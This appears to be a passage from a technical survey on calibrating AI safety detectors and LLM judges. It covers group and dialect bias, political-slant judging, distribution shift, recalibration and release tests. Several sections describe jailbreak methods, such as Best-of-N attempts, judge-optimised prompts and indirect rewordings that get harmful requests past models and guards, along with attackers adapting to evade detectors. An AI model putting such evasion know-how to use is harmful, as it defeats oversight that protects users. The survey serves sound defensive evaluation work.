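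A judge of political slant can grade single answers, as OpenAI's does, or pairs of answers to opposed requests, as Anthropic's does. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three judges rate each answer on ten values, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority, and combined the ratings into a score from −100 (furthest right) to +100 (furthest left).

Refusals can be biased too. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 templates for requests to demean people. Three models, all now old, refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender people, and least often for groups such as men and Taoists. To count refusals, they first searched for stock phrases, then had a language model sort the remaining responses. This method had an F1 of about 92% on 500 responses that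 people had labelled. But if those responses were spread evenly over the 41 groups, there would be only about 12 per group, too few to show whether the method makes the same errors for each.

### How unequal errors create or hide a gap

Each group's apparent rate follows the flag-rate identity given earlier. For groups A and B, the apparent gap is therefore

a_B − a_A = [F_B + π_B(S_B − F_B)] − [F_A + π_A(S_A − F_A)].

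If both groups have the same true rate π, this simplifies to

a_B − a_A = (1 − π)(F_B − F_A) + π(S_B − S_A).

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model writes hateful text about group B more often than about group A. For both groups, the true rate is 5% and the detector's sensitivity is 0.90. But the detector's false-positive rate is 2% on texts about A and 8% on texts about B, perhaps because B's name appears so often in online abuse.

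| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Hateful texts flagged, as a share of all texts | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Harmless texts flagged, as a share of all texts | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Apparent rate | 6.4% | 12.1% |

The model seems to write hateful text about B almost twice as often. With 1,000 texts per group, the difference would be highly significant in an ordinary statistical test, and collecting more texts would only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

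The same detector can hide a real gap between the groups. If A's true rate were 11.5%, more than twice B's, both groups would have an apparent rate of 12.1%.

When the fault is rare, differences in sensitivity between groups affect the apparent gap much less than differences in false-positive rates do. At a true rate of 5%, a 10-point difference in sensitivity changes the apparent gap by half a point, while a 10-point difference in false-positive rates changes it by 9.5 points.

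If the error rates are the same for both groups, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by S − F. The detector then can't create a gap where none exists, but its false alarms still make the ratio between the groups look smaller, as they did for attack success rates.

### Dialect, identity and language

Early toxicity classifiers had this problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that words naming a group can become false signals of toxicity if they appear too often in abusive training examples. A year later, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

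Some of the bias came from the human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect. A developer who measured a classifier's errors against the original labels would have counted many of its false alarms as correct. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a similar case in hiring, where classifiers looked unbiased until researchers corrected the test labels and found a 10-point disparity.

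Newer detectors still react to dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on prompts rewritten in several dialects and on prompts with a matching amount of random typos. African American English shifted the results of one filter, LatentGuard, by 18.75 percentage points more than typos did. Another filter reacted almost the same way to Indian English as to typos, so unfamiliar grammar alone doesn't explain the problem.

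A classifier can be accurate overall and still make more errors for some groups than for others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate-speech detectors. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.95. But on sentences that were identical except for the group named, Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against six other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often.

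The models' written reasons suggest what went wrong. Hy4 often treated a sentence about "women like you" as dislike of one person, but the same sentence about trans people as hate against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 sentence templates it missed for women. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and test sentences are simpler than most posts.

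Wang and Song also found that the models seemed to flag harmless text about some groups more often than text about others, but the difference largely vanished on matched sentences. It came mostly from the test itself, which includes reclaimed slurs only for certain groups.

#### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open detectors in eleven languages. They measured false alarms on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies quoting an insult to condemn it, and misses on hateful sentences without slurs or profanity. The table shows results for the two larger guard models in five of the languages.

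| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models have their lowest false alarm rate in Hindi, but that alone doesn't show that they treat Hindi speakers best. Qwen3Guard flagged 22.9% of the hateful Hindi sentences and 19.9% of the harmless ones, so its flags give almost no information about which sentences are hateful. Its Youden's J in Hindi is 0.03, far too low for any correction to be useful.

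Larger guard models widened the gap between languages. In nine languages, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 for the smallest model to 0.81 for each of the larger ones, but in Arabic and romanised Hindi it stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

These rates come from deliberately difficult sentences, and developers built the guard models to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three authors also work for Tuteliq, which makes the commercial detector tested in *SITO*. Even so, the differences between languages are too large to ignore. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a related fault in its own model, which still over-flags text simply because it is in a non-Latin script.

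LLM judges also have trouble across languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test of five judges in 25 languages. Their average kappa was only about 0.3, and agreement was worse in languages with little training data.

Developers also have to decide whose labels a judge should match. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that 23 open models, asked to rate offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, tended by default to agree most with White, college-educated annotators. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that demographics mattered less than how much people disagreed about a text. The two studies used different tasks and models, so developers should check both explanations on their own task.

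### Judges with political leanings

A judge of political slant needs a reliable zero point. Khetan and Khetan tested their three judges on control answers. On average, a left-leaning answer scored +50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one +15.5. Seven of the eight models studied averaged between +25 and +39. If +15.5 is neutral, those models lean left by only 9 to 23 points.

But the midpoint between the left and right controls is −6, which would put neutral on the other side of zero. The balanced answer may have leaned slightly left, or the right-leaning answer may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one. Finding out would require many control answers, rated by people from both sides. The judges agreed closely with each other, but they could also have done so if they all shared the same slant.

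OpenAI's grader has a similar difficulty, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero. OpenAI also found that emotionally charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Its models may really be more biased on those prompts, or the grader may score one side's language more harshly. Labelled answers to both kinds of prompt would help separate the two explanations.

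Anthropic compared graders and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The disagreements were largest for Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. These disagreements matter because the test is meant to detect when a model answers one side's request and evades the other's.

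A judge's verdicts can also change with the name attached to a text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models classify 200 Austrian policy statements on immigration with and without party names. The Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made it 15.9 points less likely. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with statements fell by 6.2 points when the prompt attributed them to a person from China, and by 24.4 points for statements on international relations.

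A simple test for bias is to hide the names and grade the texts again. *Poli-Bias* hid country names and found only a minor effect on its judge's scores. It also rescored every pair with a judge from another company and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Hiding names can remove context that a judge needs, so a change in scores doesn't prove bias, but it does show which scores people should review.

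### Measuring errors for each group

The most direct remedy is to measure the detector's error rates separately for each group and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to each. In the example, this gives (0.064 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 5% for A and (0.121 − 0.08) / 0.82 = 5% for B, so the false gap disappears. Using the average false-positive rate of 5% for both groups would give 1.6% for A and 8.4% for B, a bigger gap than in the raw flag rates.

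Estimating the corrected gap between groups precisely takes many labels. If the developer has unlimited verdicts and labels 100 hateful texts per group, the 95% margin of error on the corrected gap is about 4.9 percentage points with 200 labelled clean texts per group, 2.2 points with 1,000, and 1.1 points with 5,000. Most labelling budgets are therefore too small to detect a true difference of one or two points between groups.

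Larger differences in the detector's own errors are easier to find. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 labelled cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The developer needs that many clean items and that many dirty ones, so testing ten languages for a 5-point difference would take about 16,000 labels, and more if the developer also wanted results for each kind of harm.

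Comparing only the best and worst groups exaggerates the difference. If a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the developer tested 100 cases per language, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst. A bootstrap interval doesn't fix this, because the gap between a maximum and a minimum can't be negative. Sabadin and colleagues instead recommend shuffling the results among languages many times to see how large a gap chance produces, then comparing the observed gap with that.

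### Separate thresholds and multicalibration

A developer can also change the verdicts themselves by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose raising the threshold for group B cuts its false-positive rate from 8% to 2% but lowers its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70. The apparent rates are then 6.4% for A and 5.4% for B. This removes most of the false gap, but the detector now misses 30% of the hateful texts about B instead of 10%. The system must also know which threshold to use, which is simple when a text names the group. But it has to guess an author's dialect, and those guesses have their own error rate.

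Separate thresholds may not help if the classifier's scores rank comments poorly within a group. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small toxicity classifier on comments from news sites. Its error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group. Separate thresholds reduced this gap only to 19.7 points and widened the gap for comments mentioning Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points. The AUROC was 0.940 overall but only 0.763 among comments mentioning white people, and moving a threshold doesn't change how the scores rank those comments.

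Surana's classifier also had a calibration error of only 1.3% overall, but its error for each of eight identity groups was between 3.9% and 14.4%. Small samples inflate these figures, and the highest came from 83 comments. Temperature scaling changed nothing, probably because about nine in ten comments mentioned no group and the classifier was already well calibrated on those. Sending the least confident 30% of verdicts to human reviewers would have cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the gap for comments mentioning white people would still have been 11.4 points.

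Multicalibration, introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, as well as overall. Roughly, for every group g and score v,

|share of harmful items among those in g that score v − v| ≤ α,

where α is the largest error the developer will accept. Suppose 80% of all comments that score 0.8 are toxic, but only 60% of those that mention gay people. The method finds that mismatch and lowers those comments' scores to 0.6. Groups can overlap, so a correction for one may disturb another, and the procedure repeats until no large mismatch remains.

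The original paper argues that this reduces accuracy by almost nothing. However, it requires many labels. Thirteen groups and ten score ranges make 130 combinations, so even 200 labels for each would require 26,000 in total and leave a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points per combination. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that methods with formal guarantees typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which used about 448,000 comments and 13 identity groups, warns that an error measure weighted by group size can be small even when a small group's scores are badly wrong, so it also reports the error of the worst group.

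### Equal error rates or equal calibration

A developer can't satisfy every definition of fairness, even with unlimited labels. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that when base rates differ, an imperfect detector can't have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups. This is because precision depends on the base rate as well as the error rates. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% for two groups of users, and 5% of the first group's posts are harmful but only 1% of the second's. Then 70% of flags on the first group are correct, compared with 31% on the second.

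To raise the second group's precision to 70% at the same sensitivity, the developer would have to cut that group's false-positive rate to about 0.4%. Harmless posts by the first group would then be five times as likely to be flagged as harmless posts by the second. The same conflict arises with calibrated scores. Unless the base rates are equal or the detector is perfect, a score of 0.8 can mean the same thing for both groups only if their error rates differ.

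The choice should depend on what happens after a post is flagged. If the system deletes posts automatically, equal false-positive rates protect harmless users in each group equally. If reviewers use the score to decide which posts to read first, it matters more that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for everyone. A researcher who only wants to compare rates of harm between groups needs neither kind of equality, because the correction works with unequal error rates as long as they have been measured for each group.

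## When traffic, models or attackers change after calibration

A detector's error rates describe one version of the detector, on one kind of traffic, at the time of measurement. Later changes make only some of those rates wrong. The table applies if the developer keeps the same threshold.

| What changes | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Still valid | Still valid | Wrong | Wrong |
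| The clean items | Wrong | Still valid | Wrong | Wrong |
| The faulty items | Still valid | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The detector itself | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Attackers adapt to the detector | Still valid | Wrong, usually too high | Wrong | Wrong |

Calibrating to precision or probability fails whenever traffic, models or attackers change, because both measures depend on the clean items, the faulty items and the mix of the two. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) therefore recommends calibrating security detectors to a false-positive rate. Clean traffic is plentiful, while new attacks are hard to list or label.

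Suppose the example detector, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 2%, screens traffic in which 1% of requests are harmful. The last column gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate that a developer would compute without knowing that anything has changed.

| What happens | Requests flagged | Precision | Estimated rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.88% | 31% | 1.0% |
| The true rate of harm halves | 2.44% | 18% | 0.5% |
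| The false-positive rate doubles | 4.86% | 19% | 3.3% |
| The sensitivity halves | 2.43% | 19% | 0.5% |

The classifier would raise almost the same number of flags whether harmful requests fell by half or a new kind of attack halved its sensitivity. The developer would report an improvement in both cases. Telling them apart takes new labels, including some for unflagged requests.

### Clean traffic from another product

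Berlin's assumption that clean traffic is fairly stable compared with attacks may hold for one product from month to month, but it doesn't hold between products. Karne took the thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless WildChat prompts and applied them to LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. The seven detectors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of it. Both collections come from real users, so this is a separate problem from the gap between curated and real prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues found. Language may explain part of the increase, since 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS ones.

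Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts made the detectors miss more harm. Karne had a set of 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Qwen3Guard let through 245 of them at the WildChat threshold and 330 at the LMSYS threshold.

### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit by Schwinn and colleagues, examines changes in the faulty items by measuring how the accuracy of automated judges varies with the attack, the model under attack and the type of harm. The researchers applied five attack methods to four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

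They then tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and model, so random guessing would be right half the time. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B answered plain requests and 58% of the time when the larger Gemma model did. Accuracy also varied between types of harm. A different threshold wouldn't have fixed the judges' poor accuracy, since one judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack.

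These errors make some attacks look more successful than they are. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, so even a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would almost certainly report at least one false success. Another attack uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts, which can end up fooling the judge instead of the model. The human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks continued optimising.

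#### How far the coin-flip claim holds

To reduce human labelling, Schwinn and colleagues ran another judge, StrongREJECT, over all the attack outputs and had people label only the ones it flagged. The labelled responses were therefore not a representative sample of the outputs, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless one.

Auditing a judge only on responses that StrongREJECT flagged can make the judge look much less accurate than it is. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 harmless responses and StrongREJECT flags 500 of them. A second judge tends to make the same mistakes, so it flags 300 of those 500 and 95 of the other 9,500. Its false-positive rate is 60% in the audit but about 4% across all 10,000 responses. The judges in the real audit did share mistakes. One was right 59% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on responses that the other three had all got wrong.

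The audit has verification bias too. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed, so the judges' sensitivity to harm in general is unknown.

Two percentages in the paper also seem to be swapped. It describes the sample as 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Schwinn and colleagues also report that the number of responses falls with each step up the rating scale from 1 to 5, so the three harmful grades can't contain more than 60% of the total. That means only about a fifth of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were right.

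On Gao's 596 responses, which no judge had filtered, the average of the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity and specificity was about 91%. The selection of responses probably explains some of the drop from that figure, and the attacks and models explain some, but the audit can't separate the two effects. Comparisons between individual attack-model pairs are also rough, because the smallest pair had only 105 labelled responses, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

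The audit does establish that these judges were very poor at telling which of another judge's flags were right, which is a problem for researchers who confirm jailbreaks with a second judge. The judges may still do better than chance on all of an attack's outputs, most of which are plain refusals. The researchers also offer a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy, but they picked those requests by the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so the figure is probably too high.

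### Measuring sensitivity on what gets past the model

A detector in front of a language model adds protection only if the model would otherwise have complied. Karne sampled eight responses from Gemma-4-31B to each of the 647 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. Gemma answered 12 of the requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. Two people checked 200 of the answers to the indirectly worded requests and judged nearly all of them harmful.

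All seven detectors caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. For indirectly worded requests, the ratio between the two catch rates ranged from 1.1 to 6.4. Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of all 647 directly worded requests, which suggests that it would miss about 16 of the 71 that Gemma answered. It caught only 35% of those 71, so it missed about 46. Its other catches were mostly requests that Gemma would have refused anyway.

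Combining detectors hardly helped. When Karne let either detector in a pair flag a request and held each pair's combined false-alarm rate to 1%, no pair did better than the best single detector.

To check whether Gemma was answering the milder requests while detectors caught the severe ones, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. The pooled ratio for the four text-based guards stayed above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category, but wording clearly matters, because the same request was more likely to be answered and harder to detect when Karne softened it.

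A calibration can also go out of date when the protected model is updated. The update changes which requests the model answers, so the detector's sensitivity on those requests can change even if the detector and the users stay the same. When Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, the number of indirect requests answered rose from 340 to 482. Llama Guard's ratio fell from 6.4 to 3.4, although its verdict on every request had not changed.

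The drawback is that this method takes many prompts. Only 12 of the 647 blunt requests got an answer, and Llama Guard flagged six of those answers, which is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 21% to 79%. If a model refuses most harmful prompts, its developer may have to try thousands to get enough answers for a precise estimate.

### Recalibrating after an update

An update usually changes a detector's scores, so the old threshold no longer produces the same error rates. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating. Customers may have little time to do this. *Moderation Model Changed*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes a notice that the model would update automatically the next day and that customers could use a fixed version instead. Developers with custom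 thresholds should stay on a fixed version until they have tested the new one.

Berlin proposes converting the scores to a standard scale after every update, using only clean items. On this scale, 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%, so customers can keep their thresholds. In a test on card payments, Berlin set the scale with 59,706 legitimate payments and checked it on another 139,315. The false-positive rates were 1.02% at 0.3 and 0.10% at 0.5. The test shows that the conversion is accurate when one model scores two random samples of the same data, but it doesn't show whether the conversion stays accurate after a real update.

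The conversion also takes a lot of clean data. By Berlin's rule of thumb, measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 clean items, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. The conversion also doesn't measure misses. A detector that had stopped catching attacks would still fit the scale perfectly, so the developer has to test every new version on a dirty set too.

Old labels remain valid when the detector changes, because a harmful text is still harmful. The developer can rescore the old sets if nobody used them to train the new version and they still resemble the traffic. But an update can also cause errors that the old sets weren't designed to detect. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, then reset its threshold to flag 1% of WildChat prompts. Its sensitivity to indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. Its false-positive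 rate was only 0.7% on fresh WildChat prompts, but it rose from 0.6% to 16.1% on harmless prompts that Karne had rewritten in an indirect style. The guard had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm, and a routine check on ordinary traffic would have missed this. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data lowered that rate to 1.1%, with a sensitivity of 89%.

If the traffic changes gradually, a developer can reset the threshold every week or month using clean items from a recent window of time, which is called rolling recalibration. A longer window supplies more items but includes older traffic. People also have to remove harmful items from the window. Otherwise, a wave of high-scoring attacks will raise the threshold during the wave, just as the ten planted prompts raised it in Shire and Kim's experiment.

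Between resets, the overall flag rate is a useful check that needs no labels, because it is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the detector flags 0.8% of all traffic, its false-positive rate is within a 1% limit, allowing for sampling error.

### Reweighting the old clean set

Sometimes the kinds of clean item stay the same and only their proportions change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore a conformal guarantee in that case without new labels. Each calibration item gets a weight w, which is how many times as common that kind of item is in the new traffic as in the old. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) applies the idea to flagging outliers. One version of the p-value, given in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), is

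p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of clean items that score at least as high as x) / (w(x) + total weight of all clean items).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The earlier detector wrongly flags 0.5% of clean English prompts and 5.5% of other clean prompts. Its clean set has 1,000 prompts, 900 of them in English. If English falls to half of the traffic, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%. To match the new traffic, each English prompt in the clean set gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each other prompt gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Recalibrating with these weights raises the threshold enough to bring the average false-positive rate back within 1%.

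The weighted set contains less information than 1,000 unweighted prompts would. A common estimate of its effective size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 360 prompts here. In a test by Tibshirani and colleagues on noise from aircraft wings, prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 82.2% of the time after a shift. The correct weights brought this back to 90.8%, but the results varied more from trial to trial because the effective sample was smaller.

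*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the same approach covers a change in the base rate. It doesn't cover new kinds of item, because anything in the new traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026). For example, if the clean set has no prompts in Bangla, no weighting can correct for Bangla prompts in the new traffic.

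The weights are also unknown in practice, and estimating them can fail without warning. The usual method trains a small model to tell old items from new ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four safety classifiers, using the hundreds or thousands of numbers in each classifier's internal representation of a text. For three of the four, the small model separated old from new perfectly and gave every old item the same minimum weight, so the weighting had almost no effect. The effective sample size still looked ideal, at 300 out of 300.

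With each text compressed to 32 numbers, the share of jailbreaks for which Llama Guard 3's set of possible labels included the right one rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. But all of the old items were harmless and all of the new ones were harmful. This kind of weighting can't properly correct for that change, so the improvement may not carry over to real traffic.

### Adjusting as labels arrive

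Adaptive conformal inference doesn't estimate the change at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error allowance after every item:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

α is the target error rate, αₜ is the allowance in use for item t, and γ is the step size. The error errₜ is 1 if the method got item t wrong and 0 if not. With a 1% target for false alarms, one false alarm makes the detector more reluctant to flag, and 99 clean items without a false alarm cancel that out.

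Over T items, the average error rate differs from the target by at most about 1/(γT), however the traffic changes. With the step size Gibbs and Candès used, γ = 0.005, it takes about 20,000 items to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. The bound applies only to the long-run average, so a detector could flag far too much one week and nothing the next and still satisfy it.

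The method requires feedback on whether each verdict was wrong. Reviewing flagged items provides nearly all of that feedback for false alarms, but the method can't work for misses because nobody discovers most of the harmful items the detector lets through. An attacker could also abuse the method by sending harmless prompts that score high, since each false alarm raises the threshold for everyone.

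### Drift alarms

Developers can at least use an alarm to learn when to recalibrate. Leong tested one that compares a detector's latest 100 or 200 scores with a batch from the start and goes off when the distributions differ too much. In 800 simulated runs, the prompts switched suddenly from harmless ones to a different, mostly harmful set. The alarm worked properly in 86.8% of the runs. With the shorter window, it went off after an average of about 40 prompts from the new set.

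Real changes are rarely that abrupt. In another simulation, the alarm detected the change four times out of five only once new prompts made up 20% of the traffic. Two methods that accumulate small differences over time could detect the change at 4%, but they needed more than 900 prompts. The alarm's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, so the alarm, like the detector, needs to be calibrated on representative traffic.

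An alarm based on scores can't show which kind of change has happened, and it will miss an attack whose scores look ordinary. Labels help with both problems. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use PPI to combine a few human labels from each period with many automated ones. Their alarm goes off when there is high confidence that the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. They prove a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how bad the automated labels are.

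However, this alarm responds slowly to late changes because it averages errors since deployment. If the error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 13 weeks to rise more than two percentage points above 5%, even with perfect measurements.

### Attackers who adapt

Calibration on fixed data cannot limit the miss rate against an attacker who adapts to the detector. A sensitivity of 99% means that the detector catches 99% of attacks drawn from a particular mix, but an attacker can choose any text that achieves their goal and needs only one that scores below the threshold. Attackers can then reuse and share that text, so the miss rate on real attacks could approach 100% while the sensitivity on the dirty set stays at 99%.

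Collecting more labels from the same mix only gives a more precise average of that mix. Chen and colleagues point out that a guarantee on false alarms doesn't limit misses. Recalibrating after an attack becomes known restores the figures for that attack until the attacker changes it again.

A developer can instead measure how much effort it takes to get past the detector, as Anthropic did when it paid people to attack its classifiers. The result depends on the attackers' skill, time and tools, so the developer needs to repeat the measurement whenever attackers get better tools.

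## How uncalibrated detectors mislead deployment decisions

People who decide whether to release a model rarely see individual verdicts. They see a failure rate, a ranking of models, or the share of sessions that a filter interrupted. Detector errors can distort any of these and lead to the wrong decision.

### Is the failure rate below the limit?

Suppose a company will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its responses to a set of test requests are harmful. The simplest test compares the judge's flag rate with 5%. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges in Gao's audit, caught 17% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. If those rates held here, it would flag only about 4% of the responses from a model that was harmful 20% of the time, and the model would pass. With the example detector (sensitivity 0.90, false-positive rate 2%), a model that was harmful 4% of the time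 would fail, because the detector would flag 5.5% of the model's responses.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, replace this comparison with a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the model's true failure rate is at or above the limit α, and passes the model only if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough. It has four steps:

1. People label a random sample of responses. The judge grades the same sample, which gives estimates of its sensitivity S and false-positive rate F.
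2. The developer converts the limit into a flag rate, α′ = F + (S − F)α. This is the share of responses that the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit.
3. The judge grades a much larger set of n responses.
4. The model passes only if the judge's flag rate on that set is below

c = α′ − z × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/m₀].

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled sample. Setting z to 1.645 gives a model exactly at the limit about a 5% chance of passing. The margin below α′ is larger when there are fewer labels, so a developer who knows less about the judge needs a lower flag rate to pass.

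With the example detector, a 5% limit and 10,000 graded responses, α′ is 6.4% and c is about 5.6%. A model with a true failure rate of 4.1% would have an even chance of passing. With a 1% limit, c is 2.1%, barely above the detector's 2% false-positive rate, so even a model that never produced a harmful response would fail about four times in ten. Measuring the false-positive rate on 10,000 clean items instead of 1,000 would reduce that to less than once in a hundred.

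#### How the test performed

Feng and colleagues first simulated judges of varying quality, with 100 human labels, 10,000 verdicts and a limit of 25%. They then tried the method on three real datasets. In two datasets of online comments, the failures were mistakes by small language models acting as toxicity classifiers. In the third, they were unsafe responses from the model Alpaca-7B. The method kept the chance of wrongly passing a bad model at about 5%. It passed more of the acceptable models than a test based on human labels alone when the judge was good, but fewer when the judge was poor.

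Versions of the test based on prediction-powered inference usually performed even better. Feng and colleagues accept weaker performance because their method shows developers the judge's two error rates, which helps developers choose a judge. No practical method matched an ideal test that used the exact error rates.

They also derive when the judge helps. With plentiful verdicts and a randomly drawn labelled sample, the test beats human labels alone if

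(S − F)² > [α²S(1 − S)/R + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)],

where R is the model's true failure rate. For the example detector, the left side is 0.77. With a 5% limit, the right side is 0.63 for a model that fails 4% of the time, so the detector helps. With a 1% limit and a model that fails 0.5% of the time, the right side is 4.2, and the company would do better to ignore the detector. The comment experiments included a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, so they are weak evidence about the much lower limits that a company would set for dangerous content.

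#### How an unsafe model can still pass

Under the proof, the chance of a wrong pass can exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, so the excess can be large when samples are small. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the classifier that was wrong 41% of the time was tested against a limit of 30% with only 25 human labels. Among those 25 labeled answers, the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the classifier's 17 correct ones, for an estimated false-positive rate of 53%. That raised α′ to 67%. The judge flagged 45% of the larger set, which was below α′, so the classifier passed.

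Calculating the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the failure rate would have exposed the mistake, because the result would have been −17%. A judge that is better than chance can't have a flag rate below its false-positive rate, so the 53% false-positive rate had to be too high. Developers should calculate this estimate before running the test, because an impossible result would look like strong evidence of safety in the test.

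Human labels alone can fail in the same way. Another sample of 25 contained, by chance, only three of the classifier's mistakes, so the classifier passed a test that used just those labels. It correctly failed the test that used the judge's verdicts on the larger set. But the judge had made no errors on those 25 items, so the last two terms in the formula were zero, which amounts to assuming the judge was perfect on the basis of 25 labels. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds for very small samples and rare failures.

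Developers can also weaken the test by how they use it. The chance of a wrong pass rises if they choose the judge with the same labels they use to estimate its error rates, or if they keep submitting new versions. If ten unsafe versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### Which model is safer?

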